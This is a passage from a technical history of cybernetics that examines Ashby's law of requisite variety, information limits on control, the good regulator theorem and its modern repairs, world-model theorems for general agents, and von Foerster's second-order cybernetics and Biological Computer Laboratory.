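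| Disturbance | Back 0 | Back 1 | Back 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 8 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | **0** | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | **0** |
| 3 | **3** | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | **3** | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | **3** |
| 6 | **6** | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | **6** | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | **6** |

These choices reduce nine possible outcomes to three (0, 3 and 6), and no other choices can leave fewer. This is because no number appears twice in the same column of the table, meaning that no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. Each outcome can therefore appear at most three times in the table, once per column, so it can result from at most three disturbances. Nine disturbances need at least 9/3 = 3 outcomes. In logarithms, the remaining variety is at least log₂ 9 − log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

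The limit depends only on the number of responses, but success also depends on which responses they are. Suppose that only positions 8, 0 and 1 are acceptable. A regulator that can turn the dial back by 0, 1 or 2 places cannot bring it to an acceptable position after four of the nine disturbances (4, 5, 6 and 7). A regulator that can turn it back by 0, 3 or 6 places always can. After disturbance 5, for example, it turns the dial back 6 places, to position 8. Both regulators have the same variety, since each has three responses.

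### The same limit in bits

Ashby also proved a version for disturbances that are not equally likely. It uses entropy, Shannon's measure, in bits, of how uncertain or spread out a random quantity is. Let *D* be the disturbance, *R* the response and *E* the outcome, and write *H*(*D*|*R*) for the uncertainty about the disturbance that remains once the response is known. The condition on the columns becomes

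*H*(*E*|*R*) ≥ *H*(*D*|*R*),

so that for a known response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Knowing the response cannot increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, so *H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*E*|*R*), and therefore

*H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*D*|*R*) = *H*(*D*) − *H*(*R*) + *H*(*R*|*D*).

The last term cannot be negative. Dropping it leaves the usual form of the law, *H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*D*) − *H*(*R*).

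The dropped term measures how much of the regulator's behaviour is random. A regulator that picks one of three responses at random has 1.58 bits of variety, but its choice is unrelated to the disturbance, so all 3.17 bits of uncertainty (log₂ 9) remain. A regulator reduces uncertainty only through the information its responses carry about the disturbances. Ashby recognised this, and wrote that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel.

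The same reasoning explains why a thermostat always leaves some error. If it kept the temperature exactly constant, the temperature would carry no information about an open window, and the thermostat would have nothing to act on.

Entropy is an average, so it can make a regulator look better than it is. A disturbance that occurs once in ten thousand days adds almost nothing to *H*(*D*), even if it kills the animal. The counting version weights all disturbances equally.

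### When the surroundings do the work

The condition on the columns often fails. A tortoise that has pulled in its head may be struck by nine different blows and be unhurt each time. It responds to all nine in the same way, so if the blows are equally likely, *H*(*D*) − *H*(*R*) would give a minimum of 3.17 bits of variety in the outcome. The actual variety is zero, because the shell protects the tortoise from every blow.

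Ashby allowed for such cases. If each outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the minimum falls by log₂ *k*. Here *k* is 9, so the minimum drops to zero, as it should. Principia Cybernetica Web says that people often omit this correction and wrongly claim that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances. Its counter-example is a bacterium that survives in a complicated environment using only two actions, moving about at random more often or less often. This example is less decisive than the tortoise because a bacterium chooses repeatedly, and ten successive choices between two actions give 1,024 possible sequences.

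Prediction can also remove the need for information. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) derives the minimum information a regulator needs when facing a yes-or-no challenge, and notes that this bound does not apply if the challenge is predictable or if one response always works. A heating timer can warm a house on cold nights without a thermometer because nights come on schedule.

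Another way to save the law is to count two disturbances as one if the same response can deal with both, as *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) does. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, likewise count only the conditions that require distinct responses. By this count, the tortoise faces only one disturbance, and the law holds. But before counting, an engineer has to find out which disturbances need separate responses, which is often most of the engineer's work.

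Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam also point out that a system can have enough variety in total but too little of the right kind. An army of ants may have more possible behaviours than its surroundings require, yet be unable to move a large object unless the ants coordinate. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam therefore compare the system with its environment at each scale, from single parts to large groups acting together. Their test detects some failures that Ashby's single total misses, but a system that passes it at every scale can still choose the wrong response.

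### What one bit can buy

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, replaced the condition on the columns with a term for what a controller can achieve without looking. Their limit, published in 2000, is

entropy removed with feedback ≤ most entropy removable without feedback + information gathered.

A light switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller cannot reduce the one bit of uncertainty about the switch's position. If it looks first, it can make sure the switch is always off, removing one bit of uncertainty with one bit of information. If its sensor is wrong a tenth of the time, it gathers only 0.53 bits. The switch then ends up on in a tenth of cases, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, the minimum the limit allows. If the controller had a third action that turned the switch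 off whatever its position, it would need no information.

The middle term must be defined carefully. Suppose a dial has four equally likely positions, 0 to 3. Action A moves 0 and 1 to position 0 and leaves 2 and 3 alone. Action B moves 2 and 3 to position 0, 0 to 2, and 1 to 3. Either action, taken blindly, reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A controller that knows which half the dial is in can always bring it to 0. It then removes 2 bits using one bit of information, which is more than the 1.5 bits obtained by adding that one bit to the 0.5 removed by a blind action. The longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, avoids this problem by using the most that a blind action could remove from any starting distribution. In this example, that maximum is one bit, reached when the dial is known to be in one half, so the limit becomes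 1 + 1 = 2 bits.

The result covers linear and non-linear systems, and combines Ashby's buffering and his communication channel in one formula. But it takes low entropy as the aim, even though a dial that always stops at the wrong number also has zero entropy. It also applies mainly to a single step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for many steps very weak, because it leaves out what earlier measurements contribute to the present action. Some strategies can exceed that version's limit.

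### Keeping up with an unstable system

The data-rate theorem applies to control over time in systems whose errors grow by themselves, such as a stick balanced on end. It gives the minimum rate at which a controller must receive information to keep those errors bounded.

In the simplest case, the deviation from the target grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, and then a random shock moves it by up to 1 unit in either direction. The controller receives one bit per step, which indicates which side of the target the system is on. Suppose the deviation starts within 4 units. If the system is on the right, the deviation is between 0 and 4 and grows to between 0 and 6. The controller subtracts 3, which leaves it between −3 and 3, and after the shock it is still within 4 units. The same argument applies at every later step, so one bit per step is enough to keep the deviation within 4 units indefinitely.

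This method fails with a growth factor of 2.5. Each bit identifies which half of the range the system is in, but that half expands to 1.25 times the width of the whole range before the next bit arrives. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) showed that for a growth factor *a*, the smallest number of different messages that works is the whole-number part of *a* plus one, so two for 1.5 and three for 2.5. Their proof covers shocks with no fixed maximum. Every so often, the sensor uses its message to report whether the system is still within the expected range, and if it is not, the controller widens the range until it includes the system again.

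If a linear system can deviate in several independent ways, the minimum rate is the sum of log₂ *a* over the deviations that grow, where *a* is the factor by which each grows per step. Deviations that grow by factors of 1.5 and 3 need log₂ 1.5 + log₂ 3 ≈ 2.17 bits per step. By the same calculation, balancing a uniform metre-long stick on end takes about 5.5 bits a second. A longer stick needs fewer because it falls more slowly.

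In *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues extended the minimum to controllers limited by poor sensors rather than a slow communication link. They also found that sensors that supply enough bits don't guarantee a small average squared error. A controller that knows the deviation is either +100 or −100 lacks only one bit, but any single estimate could be badly wrong. Non-linear systems are harder still. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), holding such a system near one point and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems, while the same methods handle both for linear systems.

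For an engineer, the data-rate theorem's main improvement on Ashby's law is that it identifies which variety the controller must deal with, the growing deviations, and gives the minimum data rate in terms of measurable properties of the system. It can be this specific because it assumes a linear system and a definite goal, stability. Ashby assumed neither, so his law is less informative.

### Which variety, and where from?

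Ashby hoped his law would be most useful for systems too complicated for intuition. He used it to argue that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly described as total, amounted to "just 1 man-power". This is reasonable as a statement about the number of distinct decisions one man can make. But a dictator does not need to regulate every detail of his subjects' lives, and he can issue one order that millions obey. Applying the law to Hitler would require listing the outcomes he cared about and the disturbances that threatened them, and Ashby listed neither.

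The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notes *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls the law "a very simple theorem of information theory" with profound consequences. It is easier to defend calling the law a simple theorem than calling its consequences profound. The law is a true counting bound, and Ashby acknowledged that it does not rest on experiment. It can be used to prove that a regulator will fail, if someone has already established what the disturbances are and that nothing else absorbs them. Stated without those conditions, the law is a rule of thumb rather than a theorem. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) omits them when it restates the law for AI agents.

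The law also does not explain how a regulator comes to use its variety well. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) separates what a system can do from what it will do, and only what it will do helps to meet a disturbance. The dial with responses 0, 3 and 6 shows how large the difference can be. There are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to assign one of three responses to each of nine disturbances, and only one of them always keeps the dial at 8, 0 or 1. A regulator that tested whole assignments at random, as the homeostat did with its settings, would need 19,683 attempts on average. One that could recognise each disturbance and remember what had worked against it would need at most 27. Counting responses also cannot show what a regulator must have inside it, which Ashby later studied with Roger Conant in their work on the good regulator theorem.

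## Must a good regulator contain a model?

A regulator can do one fixed job well without containing anything most people would call a model. A regulator needs a model when it has to cancel a changing disturbance exactly, store information for decisions it cannot foresee, or pursue many different goals almost as well as possible. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed much more in their title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, than they proved.

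Roger Conant was an information engineer at the University of Illinois. He and Ashby noted that engineers were modelling air traffic and banking flows in the hope that this would help with control. If control required a model, the engineers could stop worrying that they were wasting their time. Neurophysiologists would also know something about what a brain must do, and Conant and Ashby hoped this would be the basis of a "theoretical neurology".

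### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby adapted their set-up from Sommerhoff's account of goal-directed behaviour, in which certain outcomes count as good, such as a gunner's hits. For their theorem, they instead measured success by the entropy of the outcome, partly because entropy also applies when an investigator can only classify outcomes, such as by the species of fish caught in a trawl.

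The theorem has three variables and an aim:

- *S* is the state of the system, which takes each of its values with a fixed probability.
- *R* is the regulator's response. A regulator is a list of probabilities, *p*(*R*|*S*), for each response in each state.
- *Z* is the outcome, which *R* and *S* together determine.
- An optimal regulator makes the entropy *H*(*Z*) as small as possible.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator follows a fixed rule, *R* = *h*(*S*), with one response for each state.

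The proof has two steps. The first shows that all the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state lead to the same outcome. Suppose it chose at random between two responses that led to different outcomes. One of these outcomes must be at least as probable overall as the other. Using the response that leads to it more often, and the other response less often, would make the probabilities more uneven and lower the entropy. For example, changing the probabilities of three outcomes from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 lowers the entropy from 1.49 bits to 1.37. But an optimal regulator already achieves the lowest possible entropy, so the two responses cannot lead to different outcomes. The second step is to pick one of the responses used in each state and always use it. This leaves the outcomes unchanged and removes the randomness, which Conant and Ashby considered unnecessary complexity.

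Suppose that each day is cold, mild or hot with equal probability, and that a regulator can see which. It can heat a room, do nothing or cool it:

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | comfortable | too cold | too cold |
| Mild | too hot | comfortable | comfortable |
| Hot | too hot | too hot | comfortable |

A regulator that cools on hot days, does nothing on mild days and tosses a coin between heating and doing nothing on cold days makes the room comfortable five times out of six. The outcome has an entropy of 0.65 bits, which falls to zero if the regulator always heats on cold days. On mild days, the regulator could toss a coin between doing nothing and cooling without affecting the outcome. The two simplest optimal regulators toss no coins. One responds differently to each kind of weather. The other cools on both mild and hot days, so nobody could tell from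 its response whether the day was mild or hot.

If the room has a furnace so powerful that heating makes it too hot in any weather, no response makes the room comfortable on a cold day. A regulator that heats every day has an outcome entropy of zero, because the room is always too hot. One that keeps the room comfortable on mild and hot days but leaves it too cold on cold days has an outcome entropy of 0.92 bits. By the 1970 criterion, heating every day is optimal. It is also a fixed function of the weather, although a constant one, so it satisfies the theorem while carrying no information about the weather.

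### The gap between the title and the theorem

Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, but wrote that these are all unnecessarily complex. They also admitted that "model" has so many possible definitions that adjusting the definition could make almost any claim true, including their title. They settled on a weak definition, which requires only that the regulator's response depend on the system's state through a fixed rule.

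The most detailed criticism is in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) by John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. He called the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. He pointed out that a regulator that only copies the state of a complicated system would count as a model of it. He also objected that Conant and Ashby describe a regulator that receives information about a disturbance, but their proof gives it the system's exact state, so it does not need to work anything out.

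In a 2016 blog post quoted in the comments on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, the mathematical physicist John Baez wrote that he got stuck on Conant and Ashby's paper because it used basic notation in nonstandard ways and did not clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion. He guessed at the core of the theorem and stated his own version.

One reader in the same discussion objected to entropy as a measure of success. If a city's streets tend to fill with garbage, a regulator can get a very predictable outcome by doing nothing. Another replied that Conant and Ashby had defined "good" to mean only good at keeping outcomes regular. That is a fair defence of the proof, but it does not help an engineer who wants a comfortable room. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) sensibly concludes that the theorem is a neat result about random variables and entropy that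 reveals little about models.

The 1970 paper's title had more influence than its theorem. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* states the title's claim as a law, without the theorem's conditions, and calls it a stronger version of the law of requisite variety. In *Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield connects the paper with later work on information and non-linear systems, and regards today's research on complex systems as a revival of Wiener's cybernetics.

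### Information for a decision not yet known

Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages. First he let the regulator see some data *X* instead of the state itself. If *X* is enough to determine the state, the simplest optimal regulator responds in the same way to any two sets of data that indicate the same state. If *X* leaves some doubt, he replaced low entropy with the highest expected utility, the average value of the outcomes. The response then depends only on the probabilities that *X* gives to the possible states. Such a regulator behaves as if it first worked out those probabilities and then acted on them, but it may not actually do so. (*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, from January 2025, also allows chance to affect the outcome after the regulator has responded.)

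To show that a regulator must really store a model, Wentworth added a delay. The regulator sees *X*, keeps a summary *M*, and later receives a second piece of information that determines which decision it faces. He then required four things:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- The information arrives in at least two stages.
- The summary contains as little information as it can without making any decision worse.
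- The later decisions are varied enough that, for any two different sets of probabilities, at least one decision has a different best answer.

Under these conditions, *M* must be equivalent to the probabilities of the possible states, given *X*.

For example, suppose someone checks the sky and the barometer this evening and writes a note for tomorrow. A steady barometer means a 20 per cent chance of rain, a slow fall means 40, dark clouds also mean 40, and a rapid fall means 70. If the only decision tomorrow is whether to carry an umbrella, which is worthwhile above 30 per cent, the note can be a single yes or no. If the decision might instead be whether to move a party indoors, which is worthwhile above 60 per cent, the note must distinguish 20, 40 and 70. The shortest note that does this records only the chance of rain, in any code, and leaves out whether a 40 came from the barometer or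 the clouds.

This is a much better argument for models than the one from 1970, because it identifies what makes a model necessary. A regulator that might face many decisions has to store information about the world, whereas it could just store the answer if it had only one decision to make. Researchers in agent foundations, who are looking for a mathematical theory of goal-directed agents, call such results selection theorems. A selection theorem states what internal structure an agent must have if it performs well enough.

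Readers of Wentworth's post applied its result to neural networks, with the training data as *X*, the weights as *M* and each new input as the later information. The comparison is useful but inexact, because a trained network does not always make the best possible decision and need not store as little information as possible.

### Cancelling a disturbance exactly

Control engineers have a more specific result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. It applies to linear systems whose properties do not change over time. According to the summary in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025), a controller that completely removes the effect of a class of disturbances, even if the system differs slightly from its description, must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances.

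The heated room from the start of this history, with a loop gain of 9, always stayed one degree cold. An integrator, which adds up past errors, can remove that last degree. Let *d* be the number of degrees by which an open window would cool the room, and *u* the number of degrees by which the heater warms it. The error is *e* = *d* − *u*. After each reading, the controller waits for the heating to take full effect and then applies the rule

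next *u* = *u* + 0.5*e*.

If *d* is 10 and the heater starts at zero, the error is 10, then 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on toward zero. The heater then goes on supplying 10 degrees although the error signal has vanished. A constant disturbance follows the rule "next *d* = *d*", and with no error the controller follows the rule "next *u* = *u*". That shared rule is the internal model. It does not contain the number 10, so the same controller will find the right setting if somebody half closes the window. (The room is cold for a while first, so Ashby was still right that a feedback regulator needs some error to act on.)

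Suppose instead that the disturbance follows the time of day and the device can cool as well as heat. With readings every six hours, *d* is 10 at midnight, 0 at dawn, −10 at noon and 0 at dusk. Each value is minus the value two readings earlier, *d*(*t* + 2) = −*d*(*t*). A controller for this disturbance needs the same rule, plus a correction:

*u*(*t* + 2) = −[*u*(*t*) + 0.5*e*(*t*)].

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *e*(*t* + 2) = −0.5*e*(*t*), so the error halves every twelve hours and soon disappears. Engineers would call this controller an oscillator. Each controller fails on the other's disturbance:

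| Controller | Constant disturbance of 10 | Daily cycle of 10, 0, −10, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator | error falls to 0 | error repeats 12, −4, −12, 4 |
| Oscillator | error settles at 13.3 | error falls to 0 |

In both failures, the room would have been closer to its setting with the device switched off.

The principle holds because an error signal of zero gives the controller no information, yet the controller has to keep producing exactly the right output, so it must generate that output itself. An ordinary on-off thermostat cannot do this, and Ruffini notes that the temperature keeps cycling around the setting instead. The controller needs a model of the disturbance but not of the room, though the designer has to know enough about the room to keep the loop stable.

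Wonham later developed an abstract version that does not require linear equations. *The Internal Model Principle* explains that this version assumes the whole system stays among the desired states and that, while it does, the controller's next state depends only on its present one. The version also treats two situations as different only if they eventually lead to different controller behaviour. Each state of the whole system then matches one state of the controller, and the two change in step. In the daily cycle, for example, one could tell the time of day from the device's last two outputs.

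Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, consider these assumptions strong. One is that the controller runs on its own, which is false of a controller that has to keep a noisy room between 19 and 21 degrees, because it must go on reacting to the noise. They found it even harder to justify another assumption, that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. They proved that when the controller does run on its own, one can treat its state as a belief about the world, meaning a list of the situations the world might be in. These beliefs change consistently from step to step, but observations never affect them.

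### Thermostats, doorstops and detectives

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, wanted a theorem that also covered simple robots and organisms, many of which manage their tasks with no apparent model. They assumed very little about the agent and let an observer choose which states of the agent and its environment together count as good. The agent is a good regulator if the good states include a group that the combined system never leaves once inside.

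They proved that an observer can always describe such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and correctly updating them when it senses something. For example, a thermostat might switch its heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The room warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one with it off. If the room starts at 19 with the heater on, the heater will always be on at 19, on or off at 20, and off at 21. An observer can therefore treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. A reading of 21 rules out the first belief, so the observer can describe switching the heater off as a correct update to the second.

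The theorem's weakness is that it applies to almost anything. A doorstop holds a door open, and by the theorem an observer can credit it with a belief about the door. But a doorstop has only one state, so the belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial model and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs about a crime change with every clue. Proving that a system has a model in this sense is therefore hardly informative until someone also shows that the model is not trivial. Virgo and colleagues also reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer must always begin by building a model. They stress that the beliefs belong partly to the observer, since another observer could describe the same system differently.

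### A regulator as a way to compress

Ruffini measured regulation by how far it simplifies a record of what happens. The complexity of a record, *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A list of room temperatures that stay at 20 has a short program, while a list that follows the weather needs a longer one. The gap Δ is the complexity of the record with the regulator off minus its complexity with the regulator on. Ruffini also measured how much the world *W* and the regulator *R* have in common by the number of bits saved when describing them together:

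*M* = *K*(*W*) + *K*(*R*) − *K*(*W*, *R*).

He gave shorter programs a higher prior probability and showed that, once the regulated record is observed, the probability of any given world and regulator is at most a constant times 2^(*M* − Δ). If the gap Δ is 800 bits and the information *M* that the pair share is only 790 bits, the bound is about a thousand times lower than if they shared 800. He concluded that a regulator that greatly simplifies the record very likely shares substantial information with the world.

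That conclusion does not follow from a bound on each pair separately. Suppose a world produces a long pattern of random noise unless somebody holds down a button, which blocks the disturbance as the shell did for Ashby's tortoise. A regulator that always holds down the button makes the record very simple, but shares almost nothing with the noise it suppresses. Each noise pattern is improbable, as the bound requires, but there are so many possible patterns that their combined probability need not be small.

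The method is also limited in practice because no program can calculate *K* for every record, so an investigator has to estimate it with file compression. The theorem also assumes that neither the world nor the regulator behaves randomly.

### Questioning a capable agent

Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied an agent that can be given many different goals instead of just one. They assumed that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. They also assumed that for every goal up to a certain length, the agent's chance of success is close to the best possible. They proved that an investigator can then work out from the agent's choices alone how the world responds to each action.

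The method is to offer the agent bets about the world. Suppose that a sticky door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, but the investigator does not know this. The investigator asks the agent to move left or right and then push the door ten times. If the agent first moves left, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times, and if it first moves right, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. When *k* is 6, going right gives a 65 per cent chance of success. When *k* is 7, going left gives a 62 per cent chance. An agent that always takes the better option will therefore switch from right to left when *k* rises from 6 to 7, and the investigator can conclude that the door opens about seven times in ten.

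Longer goals give better estimates. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, restates the bound. If the true probability is *P*, the agent can handle goals of *n* steps, and it always achieves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible chance of success, then the estimate is wrong by at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

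For the door, with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,001.

Cifuentes also extended the result to agents that sometimes choose at random and to worlds that the agent can see only partly. Random choices could hide what an agent knows, but an agent that randomises too much performs badly. If it always achieves at least 90 per cent of the best chance of success, it must favour the better of two options whenever that option succeeds more than about 56 per cent of the time. An investigator who asked often enough could therefore still detect the door's switch from right to left. The proof works for any δ below one-half, although the estimates are less accurate than for an agent that never randomises.

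The original theorem requires an agent to succeed on a number of goals that grows doubly exponentially with their length. Cifuentes reduced this requirement to goals that combine only two alternative sequences of steps. The number of these goals still grows exponentially, so no real agent will have been tested on all of them.

### What the theorems establish together

The results use the word "model" in several ways, and they differ in how much they assume:

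| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | The regulator knows the state and minimises entropy | The simplest optimal response is a function of the state | A constant response qualifies |
| Wentworth | Best decisions, minimal memory, varied later decisions | The memory is equivalent to the probabilities of the states | Real systems rarely meet the conditions exactly |
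| Francis and Wonham | A linear system and exact, robust cancellation | The controller contains the disturbance's rule | Approximate control may not need the rule |
| Baltieri and colleagues | The controller runs on its own once on target | Its states work as consistent beliefs | Observations never change the beliefs |
| Virgo and colleagues | No randomness, and some good states that the system never leaves | An observer can assign consistent beliefs | The beliefs may be trivial |
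| Ruffini | No randomness, and a simpler record with the regulator on | Any one pair that shares little information is improbable | Many such pairs together may be probable |
| Richens and colleagues | A fully visible world and near-best performance on all goals up to a given length | The agent's choices reveal how the world works | The set of goals is enormous |
| Cifuentes | Fewer goals, with random choices and partial visibility allowed | The choices still reveal it | Random choices make the estimate less accurate |

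Together they support the claim that if an agent performs nearly as well as possible on a wide enough range of goals, its choices must depend on how its world works, in enough detail for an outsider to recover that information. The claim depends mostly on the range of goals. On a single task, a doorstop or a furnace that never switches off can succeed with no information about the world. Wentworth's regulator and Richens and colleagues' agent need that information because they have to be ready for many tasks.

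The claim does not cover how an agent stores the information or whether it plans by consulting it. An agent with a vast table of memorised best moves would pass Richens and colleagues' test, with the facts about the door spread over thousands of entries. This is a much looser sense of "world model" than many engineers have in mind. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things now called world models, and calls the term surprisingly ambiguous.

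### Why a world model does not reveal a goal

Knowing an agent's model of the world does not reveal its goal, since a courier and a burglar may have the same accurate plan of a building. Richens and colleagues describe three related problems. Planning uses a world model and a goal to work out how to act. Inferring a goal requires the agent's behaviour and a world model. Their theorem recovers the world model from the behaviour and the goal. An investigator must therefore know the agent's goal before learning anything about its world model from its choices.

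The other theorems also take the goal as given. In Francis and Wonham's theorem, an engineer specifies the temperature to hold, and in Virgo and colleagues', an observer chooses which states count as good. Ruffini infers an objective from behaviour, but it is the same for every successful regulator, which acts as if it were trying to make the record simple. The inferred objective therefore cannot distinguish a thermostat set to 20 degrees from one stuck at 35.

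A narrow agent may reveal more about its purpose than a general one. If the weather note records only whether the chance of rain is above 20 per cent, it is useful only for a decision whose threshold lies between 20 and 40 per cent, which is a clue that it was written for the umbrella decision. A note that gives the exact chance of rain would be useful for any decision that depends on rain, so it contains no clue about which one its writer had in mind.

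## Why did some cyberneticians turn to studying the observer?

Some cyberneticians turned to studying the observer because applying a theory of feedback requires someone to decide where the system ends, which quantities to measure and what the system's goal is. The theorems about regulators assume that an engineer or onlooker has already made those decisions. From the late 1960s Heinz von Foerster, the physicist who had edited the Macy proceedings, argued that the theory should also include the person who makes them. He called this second-order cybernetics. He was addressing a real problem, but his most general answers gave experimenters very little to test.

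### Observers inside the loop

A heating engineer might define the system as a room and its thermostat, so the setting of 20 degrees comes from outside the system. A landlord might also include the tenant, who turns the thermostat down when gas bills are high, so the setting becomes one of the system's variables. Either boundary is valid, but because the landlord sends the bills, he is part of the system he is describing.

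An observer inside a system can also spoil his own predictions. Suppose that 1,000 drivers would cross a bridge if they expected to have it to themselves, and that every two cars in the published forecast keep one driver at home. A forecast of 1,000 cars brings only 500, and a forecast of 500 brings 750. The forecaster needs a number *F* that is still right after the drivers have heard it:

*F* = 1,000 − *F*/2, so *F* ≈ 667.

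Herbert Simon used this kind of argument in 1954 to show that, under fairly mild conditions, a pollster can publish an election forecast that stays correct after voters react to it. So an observer who is part of the system can still make a prediction that turns out right or wrong.

### From Mead's talk to von Foerster's programme

Margaret Mead raised the problem in a practical form when she spoke at the first conference of the American Society for Cybernetics in 1967. She described the founding of a society for general systems theory in Atlanta in 1955, where she had suggested that the founders use their theory to work out what size and kind of society they wanted, and they had laughed. She urged the cyberneticians at the conference to consider "what in thunder we are founding". At the end of her talk, as reproduced by the American Society for Cybernetics (2010), she asked how many members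 they wanted, which groups to leave out, and whether to plan for the society to end in ten years.

Mead's talk was untitled when von Foerster edited the proceedings. Sweeting (2025), in *Planning Organizations in Relation to Their Purposes*, reports that von Foerster called it "Cybernetics of Cybernetics" himself because Mead was away on fieldwork and he could not reach her. Sweeting thinks her idea may go back to a letter Gregory Bateson sent her in 1944, about how fast a teaching programme could grow before newcomers overwhelmed its way of thinking. He finds her proposal broader and more practical than what von Foerster made of it. Her proposal was also easier to test, since it could have been checked by counting the members ten years later.

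According to Umpleby, von Foerster introduced the term "second-order cybernetics" in 1974. First-order cybernetics deals with observed systems, and the observer states the system's purpose. Second-order cybernetics deals with observing systems, and the observer also states his own purpose. In *Notes on an Epistemology for Living Things*, von Foerster (2003) held that the environment contains no information, because what a description tells people depends on what they can infer from it.

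He mainly objected to the rule that a scientist should keep the observer's properties out of the description. He called this nonsense, because nobody can describe anything without being able to observe. If judges listed the properties that make a picture obscene, he said, we would learn a good deal about the judges and little about pictures. In another lecture, which he reprinted in *Understanding Understanding* (2003), he pointed out that it takes a brain to write a theory of the brain, so a complete theory would have to explain how somebody came to write it.

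The argument about brains is sound, but it applies only to a complete theory. A physiologist can explain a reflex without explaining how she wrote her article about it. The attack on objectivity is weaker, because scientists ask that different observers get the same result, not that a description have no observer. Observers usually agree when they read a thermometer, though they often disagree when they judge a painting.

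A better example from von Foerster is the string of digits 8, 5, 4, 9, 1, 7, 6, 3, 2, 0. It looks random, and its shortest description seems to be the string itself. But the English names of the digits are in alphabetical order. He concluded that people invent order instead of discovering it. The example does show that how orderly something looks depends on the language used to describe it. Once English is chosen, though, anyone can check that the order is alphabetical. The choice of language also matters less for long records. A program that translates one computer language into another has a fixed length, so the shortest descriptions in the two languages can differ in length by no more than that.

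### The laboratory in Illinois

Von Foerster worked on memory and electron tubes before he turned to the philosophy of observation. In Vienna after the war, he worked out a formula for how people forget and fitted it to data from published experiments. His publisher sent the paper to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who did not believe any of it but could find no mathematical error. The paper won him McCulloch's support and, from 1949, a place at the Macy meetings and a post at the University of Illinois, where he ran a laboratory for electron tubes. After a sabbatical with McCulloch and Rosenblueth, he opened the Biological Computer Laboratory on 1 January 1958.

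The BCL's early work used fairly conventional methods. Müller (2000), in *A Brief History of the BCL*, describes research on white blood cells and a machine called the Numarete, which counted the objects placed in front of it. It used photocells connected in a network of McCulloch–Pitts neurons, all working at once. A single row of photocells is enough to show how a network can count without a program. If each unit fires only when its own cell is in shadow and the cell to its right is lit, each object makes exactly one unit fire, at the object's right-hand edge, however wide the object is.

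Von Foerster and two colleagues also fitted a curve to about two thousand years of world population estimates, and on this curve the population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. Müller says the curve predicted population better than traditional demography into the 1980s. It gives about 5.0 billion people for 1990, when the true figure was 5.3 billion, but more than 26 billion for 2020, when the true figure was 7.8 billion.

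The laboratory depended on outside money. Of the 25 grants that Müller lists, 15 came from the Air Force, one from the Navy and one from the Army. The rest came from civilian agencies and two private foundations. The laboratory never produced anything the armed forces used, and the Air Force paid for work as remote from weapons as Gotthard Günther's research on logics with more than two truth values.

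In 1969 Congress ended this arrangement by passing the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted military research money to projects with a direct military purpose. Its supporters opposed the war in Vietnam, but as Müller notes in *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, it paradoxically cut off basic research and spared research for war. At about the same time the Air Force closed the office that had supported von Foerster, and the two officials who ran it lost their positions. In July 1970 von Foerster wrote that he was in Washington almost every second week, looking for a door that nobody had yet walled up. Air Force grants formally continued until September 1972, but by that August he was paying the laboratory's one remaining employee with his own money.

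He kept applying, and in February 1972 he and his colleagues asked the National Science Foundation for $917,841 over four years to develop a computer system that citizens could question in ordinary language. It would reply with an answer or a further question, and add the user's question to its store of knowledge. Such systems are now common, but the laboratory never got beyond prototypes. One anonymous referee that year called a proposal from the group "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction".

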